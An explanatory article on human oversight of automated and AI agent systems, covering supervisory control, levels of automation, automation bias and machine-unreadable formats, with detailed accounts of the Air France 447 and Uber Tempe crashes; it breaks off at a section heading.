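# Human control over tasks delegated to AI systems, and whether people can oversee machine-only formats

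## The basic ideas of delegation, supervision and handover

Delegating a task to an automated system means giving the system the authority to carry it out, including some choice of how to do it. Pilots delegate to autopilots, drivers to cruise and steering systems, and programmers to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. The person who delegates usually keeps the right to approve, watch, correct, stop or review the work, and to take it back. Using that right is called human oversight. Engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades, at first in undersea vehicles, process plants and cockpits, and much of the vocabulary for AI agents comes from their work. A newer difficulty is that some AI systems do part of their work in forms that people cannot read.

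Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a train to a wedding in another city. Before the agent starts, she can tell it to spend at most £80, choose a train that arrives by noon, and ask before paying. While it works, she can watch the browser window and stop the agent if it is about to buy a ticket for the wrong Saturday. Afterwards, she can read the confirmation and, if the railway allows it, exchange the ticket. Setting terms beforehand takes little effort, but she has to foresee what might go wrong. To intervene during the work, she has to be looking at the right moment. Reviewing the booking afterwards lets her judge the whole result, but it may be too late to undo it.

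Working programmers seem to use all of these openings. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described configuring agents before giving them any instruction, planning jointly with them, monitoring them and reviewing their output. Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' employer, Microsoft, so developers elsewhere may well work differently.

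It is often unclear what a person is approving. A traveller who clicks "confirm" may be accepting the price, the route, the agent's interpretation of "by noon", or the website it took the timetable from. The blogger Haldar calls the phrase "human in the loop" a cop-out for this reason, and asks whether someone who has clicked a button a hundred times could still rescue the task on the next attempt.

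### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated process, watches it and steps in when necessary. Undersea work was an early setting for the idea, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could direct remote vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer's help. The operator of one experimental arm of that period could steer it with a hand controller, or store a series of commands for taking a nut off a bolt and let the computer run them. The operator could interrupt the program by pressing a stop button or pulling on the controller.

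Even this simple arrangement had a problem with handover, the passing of control from a system to a person, whether the system requests it or simply stops. The arm moved while the program ran, but the hand controller stayed where it was. When the person took over, the two positions no longer matched and had to be realigned before the person could steer.

Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, explain how the stages connect. The supervisor settles on goals and constraints, translates them into instructions for the machine, and observes the result. To intervene, the supervisor either returns to teaching with revised instructions or takes more direct control. The supervisor then uses the lessons from a finished run to plan the next one.

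How much the supervisor has to do depends on how much the computer does, which Sheridan and Verplank graded on a scale of ten levels. In the train booking example, the computer at the second level lists possible trains, and the traveller chooses one and buys the ticket. At the fifth level, it selects a train and buys the ticket if she approves. At the eighth, it buys the ticket and tells her what it did only if she asks. Graded scales have since spread to driving automation and AI agents, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to the undersea work.

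A single number for how much of a job is automated doesn't show which part the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For example, an agent might collect and rank all the timetables, leave the choice of train to the traveller, and then fill in the payment form. The traveller has less control than she seems to, because she is choosing from a list the agent made and has no way of noticing if it left out the best train.

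Involving people in every step does not reliably help either. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which performance was worse when people and a computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before each action has little autonomy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that someone can also give a weak model broad credentials. Zhu and Cai distrust any single scale of autonomy and warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A similar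 worry lies behind the demand for "meaningful human control" of weapons, which means control beyond formal authority.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why a takeover button may be of little use. It deals mainly with process plants, where a computer runs normal production and a human operator handles anything abnormal. Other observers had also noticed this kind of job spreading, and the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

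Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and there may be no planned support for doing them. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

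Taking over a task requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new target with very few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around it. A former expert who has spent a long time watching a computer run the process may perform like the novice. He will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than average.

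Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when it is rarely used. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom instruction is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act on an alarm at once has no time to do this.

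Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring a log does not keep the operator attentive, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

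Monitoring has another problem that better attention would not solve. Bainbridge called the operator's job an "impossible task" because the plant uses a computer that does the work better than the operator can. The computer takes more dimensions into account, and does so faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a doubtful standard.

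Reliability makes these problems worse. A system that rarely fails gives the operator little practice and little reason to keep watching it. It may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, though nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

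Bainbridge supports her argument with other people's studies, and she does not show that automation makes control worse overall. In one of those studies, pilots in a complex cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot, although manual control was better for a single simple loop. Her argument is strongest where time is short. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, but she advised that a plant that can stop cheaply should do so automatically. She granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

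That exception covers a good deal of office work. A programmer with a bad piece of code often has an hour to think about it, and some programmers have stopped trying to watch their coding agents. Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers supervising such agents and added a stage called "wait" to Sheridan's scheme, for the time when the agent runs and the person attends to something else. One participant used it for "other work, or I just watch YouTube." The researchers also made review a separate stage, because participants treated it as distinct from monitoring. In 30 online discussion threads among developers, they then marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring, though what people post about is only a rough indication of how they spend their time.

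Waiting avoids the half-hour limit on attention, but it does not stop skill and knowledge from fading. It also makes the review more important, because that is when the developer has to understand work done by another person or an AI system.

### The out-of-the-loop problem, automation bias, misuse and disuse

Later researchers called the condition of Bainbridge's operator the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch a system instead of doing the task lose awareness and skill, which makes them slow or wrong when they must take over. Lapses of attention contribute to the problem, as do the change from actively seeking information to passively receiving it and any change in the feedback that reaches the person.

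Automation bias is a different failure, and it can affect someone who is paying full attention. It is the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system misses. The traveller shows the first tendency if the agent reports that no direct train exists and she books a connection, even though a timetable on her desk lists a direct one. She shows the second if the agent does not mention a strike on the day of the wedding and she does not think to check.

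People can also trust automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse means that people switch the automation off, ignore it or use it less than they should. It is commonly caused by false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the event being detected is rare.

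When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose an alarm catches every real fault but also sounds in 1 percent of checks on a healthy system. If one check in 10,000 meets a real fault, 10,000 checks will produce about 100 false alarms and one true one. An operator who ignores the alarm will be right about 99 percent of the times it sounds, but will miss the fault. Making the alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss some real faults, and an operator who has come to trust it will miss those too.

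Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, much as it did in the plants Bainbridge described. On this view, telling operators to pay more attention blames them for a fault in the design of their job.

### Formats that people cannot use

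The supervisor's difficulties discussed so far involve attention and practice, and the displays and records were meant for human readers. A machine-only format is a representation that machines can act on but that people cannot in practice read and use without a tool. Whether a record fits this definition depends on whether a person can see it, understand it, and change it so that the task continues as they want. These three questions are easily confused.

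The table applies the questions to three records that an agent might keep while it books the train. All of them are made up.

| Record | Can a person see it? | Can they understand it? | Can they change it to steer the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text: "Take the 9:15, change at York, spend at most £80." | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent works from this text |
| Private jargon: "R2 clr, hold Q4 til flip, then std-b" | Yes | Only with a key to the terms | Editing is easy, but its effect is a guess |
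| A list of numbers: 0.12, −1.87, 0.44 and thousands more | Yes, if software prints it out | Not without a tool | Overwriting a number is possible, but hitting on the right one is not, without a tool |

The list of numbers stands for a hidden state, the form in which a neural network holds its intermediate results. If the traveller printed it out, they would have every figure in front of them, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs. Dhanorkar and colleagues make a related point, drawn from earlier research on oversight, that placing a person in the loop is not enough because that person also needs "epistemic access", a way of knowing what the system is doing.

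People can read some formats made for machines. When an agent calls a piece of software through a typed interface, the call names an operation and its arguments, for example "buy ticket" with a date and a price. Zhu and Cai regard such calls as the most legible kind of action an agent can take, because the receiving service can check and record each one. A programmer can also read them easily. The private jargon is harder to use, even though it looks more like language.

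Plain English does not guarantee that a person can change anything. Feng and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to research the economic impact of generative AI. The agent first drafts a readable plan. If the user is a collaborator, they can edit the plan directly and take over the work at any time. If the user is a consultant, they may only be able to send a message asking for changes, after which the agent writes a new plan. A text may also only report choices that the system made elsewhere, in which case editing it does not change the task.

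Stopping a system requires much less than correcting it. The traveller can halt the agent without understanding the numbers in its hidden state, and if no payment has been made, that may be all she needs to do. To correct the agent's work, she has to find the error and know how to fix it. A tool that translates the numbers into words may help, but someone still has to notice when the translation is wrong.

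Bainbridge wrote that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can understand, and work at a speed they can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient approach. Otherwise, operators who disagree with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to see how far they agree with it.

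## Air France 447: an autopilot hands back control

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot had switched itself off. The two copilots in the cockpit then lost control of the aircraft, although its engines were working normally. It hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

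A crew in that position cannot stop the machine and think, and Bainbridge worried most about this kind of takeover. Search teams found the wreckage in 2011 at a depth of 3,900 metres and recovered both flight recorders, so investigators could compare the pilots' words with the instrument readings. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air safety investigation authority, describes the flight second by second. BEA reports do not assign blame.

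### How the aircraft measured its speed

An A330 has three Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air and measure its pressure, which computers use to calculate airspeed. Each probe feeds a separate system, so pilots can normally compare the speeds on the captain's display, the copilot's display and a standby instrument. The probes are heated, but at high altitude ice crystals can collect inside a tube faster than the heater melts them. The blockage usually clears after a minute or two.

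The flight-control computers also depend on these speeds. When a pilot moves the sidestick, the computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a control law. Under "normal law" they limit the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and no longer produce enough lift to hold the aircraft up. Normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

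The computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, they discard it. If the remaining two also disagree, or if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to "alternate law". This mode replaces the protection against stalling with a stall warning, so pulling back on the stick can now stall the aircraft, even though the stick looks and feels the same.

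### From disconnection to stall

Shortly after 2:00 (all times are UTC), the captain listened to the two copilots' briefing and left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The copilot on the left, who was monitoring, was 37 and had 4,479 hours on it. They were cruising at 35,000 feet near a line of storms and had turned slightly left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

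At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The recorded speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers could detect that the readings were implausible but had no measurement that identified ice as the cause. They changed to alternate law, and the system that controls engine thrust disconnected too. The blocked probes also affected the altimeters, which would have shown a drop of about 300 feet although the aircraft had not descended.

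The crew could infer a lot from this. Within 11 seconds the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and noticed the change of control law. Air France had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, in which pilots set the nose angle and engine power to known values that keep the aircraft safe. Neither pilot called for it. The cockpit's central warning screen listed the systems that had dropped out, and the monitoring pilot read its messages aloud in no clear order. The screen did not call up the procedure, so the crew had to recognise the situation and remember where to look.

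A gust had rolled the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying corrected with large, rapid movements of the stick and raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. When the BEA simulated the flight with no stick input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its altitude and nose angle changed little. Nobody knows why he pulled back. The false loss of altitude shown on the instruments may have contributed, though it was small compared with the climb that followed.

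The monitoring pilot saw the climb and asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. At 2:10:36 the speed on the left display became valid again, at 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before the climb. By 2:10:49 the nose was pitched up a little over 6 degrees and the roll was under control. The original fault was nearly over, and the aircraft had not yet stalled.

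Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall", a cricket-like noise and a warning light. A pilot escapes a stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack. The crew moved the thrust levers to the highest setting, and the flying pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet, where its angle of attack was 16 degrees. Meanwhile the horizontal stabiliser on the tail moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up over about a minute and stayed there until the end of the flight.

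Some of the displays make this reaction easier to understand. The flight director is a pair of crossbars that shows the pilot how to steer along a calculated path. The bars disappeared when the measured airspeeds disagreed and reappeared automatically whenever two of the speeds matched. For ten seconds during the climb, they returned in a mode set to climb at 6,000 feet per minute. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, which covers most of the long stall warning, they were set to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The unreliable-speed procedure requires pilots to switch the flight director off, but nobody did. The recorders cannot show whether the flying pilot was following the bars.

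An arrow beside the speed reading may have misled him too. It shows what the speed will be in ten seconds if the current trend continues. As the right-hand probe cleared, its reading jumped, and the arrow probably indicated a strong acceleration at about the moment the stall warning started. Pilots learn to fear flying too fast, and raising the nose slows an aircraft down. No display showed the angle of attack, the one measurement that would have made clear whether the aircraft was near a stall or flying too fast.

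There was also good evidence of a stall. The airframe began to vibrate at about 2:10:53, and within four seconds the vibration had probably reached a level that test pilots later judged strong enough to deter them from continuing. About 15 seconds after the stall warning began, all three speed readings agreed at 185 knots. But the crew had just seen those instruments fail and had little reason to trust them so soon. The BEA also cites research suggesting that busy people tend to disregard a sound that conflicts with what they see.

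### The warning that stopped

The captain came back at about 2:11:42. The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds when it stopped, within seconds of his return, even though the stall had become far worse. The aircraft was passing through about 35,000 feet, the height at which the captain had left it, and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Its angle of attack was above 40 degrees, although its nose pointed no more than 15 degrees above the horizon.

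The warning stopped because the software treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the computers cannot trigger the warning without a valid angle. This rule prevents false alarms when too little air is flowing past the angle-of-attack sensors for them to work properly. In this stall, the measured speeds fell below the limit even though the ice had gone.

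At 2:12:02 the flying pilot said that he had no more displays, and his colleague agreed that they had "no valid indications". About 15 seconds later the flying pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid again, and the stall warning came back.

People who take over from an automatic system have missed much of what led up to the problem, so they have to try something and watch how the machine responds. On Flight 447, a correct action could bring the stall warning back, and waiting could make it stop. A smoke alarm would mislead people in the same way if it cut out when the smoke was too thick for its sensor. Opening a window would thin the smoke and set the alarm off, and closing the window would stop it, so someone who relied on the alarm would keep the window shut.

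The crew could not even have learned to interpret the stall warning in reverse. It came on ten more times before the impact, and the BEA linked two of those to the pilot pulling the nose up. Before the long warning, it had also sounded twice, for less than a second each time, just after the autopilot disconnected. The investigators calculated that these two warnings should have lasted longer, but the iced probes had probably raised the threshold for triggering them, which nobody in the cockpit could see.

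Silence from the stall warning could mean either that the wings were not stalled or that the computers could not determine whether they were. A separate message that the warning was unavailable would have distinguished the two cases. The warning could also be designed to stay on until a valid reading shows that the danger has passed, though this would cause some false alarms.

The captain had the hardest job, because he heard at most a few seconds of the long warning and would have needed the copilots to tell him about it. The copilots were no longer certain which of them was flying. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot had said "controls to the left" and taken over, and the other pilot took control back almost at once without saying so. Both were moving their sticks at about 2:13:47, roughly 40 seconds before the recordings ended. When the recordings ended, the nose was still 16 degrees up and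 the aircraft was falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute.

### Other crews with the same fault

If the displays were confusing, other crews should have had trouble with them too. The BEA examined 13 other cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable speed. The BEA found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure, yet all of them kept their aircraft within safe limits. They generally held the nose where it was or descended. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by about 1,000 feet.

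These cases suggest that the fault did not make a crash inevitable and that competent crews could also overlook the procedure. The airlines relied on a written response that pilots almost never used, and most crews came to no harm without it because the airspeed readings returned before anyone had made a large mistake. The sample is biased because the investigators could study only flights with enough data and a report from the crew.

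A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003 came closer to disaster. At least two probes iced up, and both pilots pulled their sticks back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them all the way. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. The pilots had made the same first mistake as the Air France 447 crew, but they believed the warning and pushed the nose down hard. They recovered, and the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet.

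### Experiments on awareness and skill

One explanation for such failures is the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested this by giving people a navigation task and the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer.

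Some parts of manual flying skill last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. Even so, when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 assigned segments and close to the assigned altitude in 43 of 48.

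The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. The researchers took away the computer that normally handles navigation and had them use radio beacons, which all 16 had trained on but no longer practised with. Most could tune the equipment correctly, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven announced or used the wrong point for breaking off the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

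The same experiment included a fault similar to the one on Flight 447. The researchers blocked the simulator's pressure system so that every speed reading was false, and disabled the automatic alerts that would have pointed to the failure. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the problem. But 15 also followed the false speed until they triggered a stall warning. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose and only five added power. Half of the pilots triggered the warning no more than twice, and the other half triggered it four to 13 times.

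The pilots who did worst were often those whose minds wandered. About every two minutes during the session, an experimenter asked them whether they were thinking about the flight. The share of unrelated thoughts correlated strongly with the number of stall warnings (r = 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots whose minds habitually wander while the automation flies lose more of their ability to handle unusual failures. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study had only 16 pilots and did not experimentally control how much they daydreamed.

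The test was harsher than an airline flight because the other pilot in the cockpit was working for the researchers and offered no advice. But it was also easier, because the pilots showed their steering skills while arriving at an airport. The results therefore do not establish that those skills hold up at 35,000 feet, where the margin between cruising and stalling is small. An A330 cruises at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning.

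A 2014 meta-analysis examined whether more automation makes takeovers worse in general. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, it calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by performance. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means always with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, one of the 18, the figure for manual performance after failure was −0.84.

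The trade-off looked steepest where the automation went from supplying and analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that included this shift, the average for routine performance rose to 0.68, while the average for performance after failure fell to −0.90. If this pattern holds generally, a system that presents its analysis and leaves the choice to a person gives up some efficiency but keeps that person much better prepared for a failure. An autopilot in cruise is well past this shift. However, the −0.90 figure appears to rest on only two experiments, and most of the 18 experiments tested students on simulated tasks.

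Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so they would rather derive principles from observing the work itself. Flight 447 gives that objection some support. A laboratory task might have captured the loss of awareness, but probably not a stall warning that stopped because of a rule about slow airflow. Still, what the pilots did in the 747 simulator agrees with the general finding that performance suffers when people take over.

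### Safer flying and worse handovers

Automation has nevertheless made flying safer overall. On Flight 447, the autopilot steadily countered light turbulence until it disconnected, and normal law would have stopped the pilot from stalling the aircraft had it remained active. Airline accidents have become much rarer as automation has spread, but engines, weather radar and training also improved over those decades, so the decline is not all due to automation.

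This is a good reason to keep autopilots, but it does not show that people are ready to take over from them. A made-up example shows how automation can reduce accidents overall even as crews get worse at taking over. Suppose ten million flights without automation would lead to ten accidents. Automation prevents eight of them, but unexpectedly hands back control 100 times. If crews fail in one of those handovers, there are three accidents in total. If their skills fade and they fail in four, there are six, which is still fewer than ten, although each handover has become four times as dangerous.

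In both cases, an airline that looked only at its total would see an improvement over manual flying. To find out whether handovers are getting worse, it would have to count them separately, including the ones that ended well. It could also test crews with unexpected failures. Both are difficult when real handovers are rare.

### Changes after the crash

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations on subjects including pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design and aircraft certification. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that the crash led to new rules for speed sensors and changes in pilot training. Better sensors make a sudden handover less likely, while training and clearer displays are meant to help the crew when one happens.

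It is harder to be confident about training than about the sensors. The flying pilot on Flight 447 had a simulator session in February 2009, four months before the accident, as part of a programme that included an exercise on unreliable speed. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the three failures than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does little to prepare pilots for strange ones. They recommend practising the mental skills more often. They also suggest that pilots could follow the automation's work more actively, but are unsure this is possible because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

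That experiment took place within five years of the crash, so it cannot show how well the later training works. A convincing test would compare how today's crews and crews trained under the old rules handle an unexpected loss of speed readings. In 2026, news about the accident has concerned who was responsible for it.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The earlier court had found that the companies made mistakes, but did not find it proven that those mistakes caused the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the earlier court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.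 Air France was accused of not training its crews for iced probes, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines about the fault. An AP investigation had found that Airbus knew of problems with this type of probe from at least 2002.

The judgment goes much further than the investigators did. Most of the six events in the BEA's account of the cause are things the crew did or failed to do, such as making inappropriate control inputs and not recognising the stall. Both accounts can be right about the facts, since a company can be at fault for leaving a crew unprepared even if the crew made the errors. They differ on how much anyone could reasonably expect of two people who had to take over in the middle of a fault. Both companies have said they will appeal, and Airbus (2026) is taking its case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases.

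## Cars that ask the driver to take over

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The crew of Flight 447 knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected, but the operator in Tempe got no warning until a fifth of a second before the collision, so she would have had to spot the danger herself. Regulators now require some cars to give the driver enough notice to take over, keep driving while the driver gets ready, and stop if nobody responds. Whether this works depends on how quickly someone who has been reading or watching a film can understand the traffic on a motorway.

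### The crash in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving software, cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph.

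The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. It predicted an object's movement partly from its type, so it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it had no earlier positions for Herzberg and usually treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

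| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car or the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No change |
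| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The car recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The operator turned the wheel |

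Uber had built in the delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car covered about 19 metres during that second. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

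Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies in which its software delayed its response, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. An alarm at that point would have given her only 1.2 seconds, and it would also have sounded for every false detection. Omitting the alarm avoided those false alerts but left the operator to detect real emergencies without help.

She was in a poor position to do that. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Streaming service records show that her account played a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's route, but the tablet had recorded no input from her at that time.

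An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. The car was leaving a bend when the radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a bend do not usually look outside their lane. Once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before the impact, she would have been clearly visible under the streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start braking.

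Uber had also removed other protections. Until the autumn of 2017 each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, without any action by the driver. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

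Uber trained operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. Cameras in the cars could have shown whether they did, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When supervisors did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so one person's bad habits are not enough to explain the crash. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe at the time of the crash.

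The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Work like this leads people to expect that nothing will happen. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay. It also changed the software to keep an object's past locations when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the collision.

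### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board does not decide legal fault, and prosecutors treated Uber and the operator very differently.

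The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county. That county's attorney replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

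She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on a different phone, and that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

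Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, had already used the crash to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation for working properly.

Elish, an anthropologist, thinks responsibility can end up with the operator even if no one is looking for a scapegoat, because of how people define a working system. If an autopilot meets its certification standard whenever it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, a failed takeover counts as the pilot's failure. News coverage can have the same effect. In Tempe, widely shared video showed the operator looking down and then gasping, but the public couldn't see the software's changing classifications until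 investigators published them. Within days of the crash, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault.

The concept only partly fits this crash. The operator had some control, since she had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, and she was breaking a rule she knew about. But Uber could have predicted the lapse. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and says people are consistently very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures. Uber relied on a person for a task people do badly, and removed the colleague and the automatic brakes that might have compensated. It is responsible for that decision even though the operator also behaved badly. The criminal courts dealt only with the operator, whereas in the Air France case the Paris appeal court convicted the companies.

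### How a planned handover works

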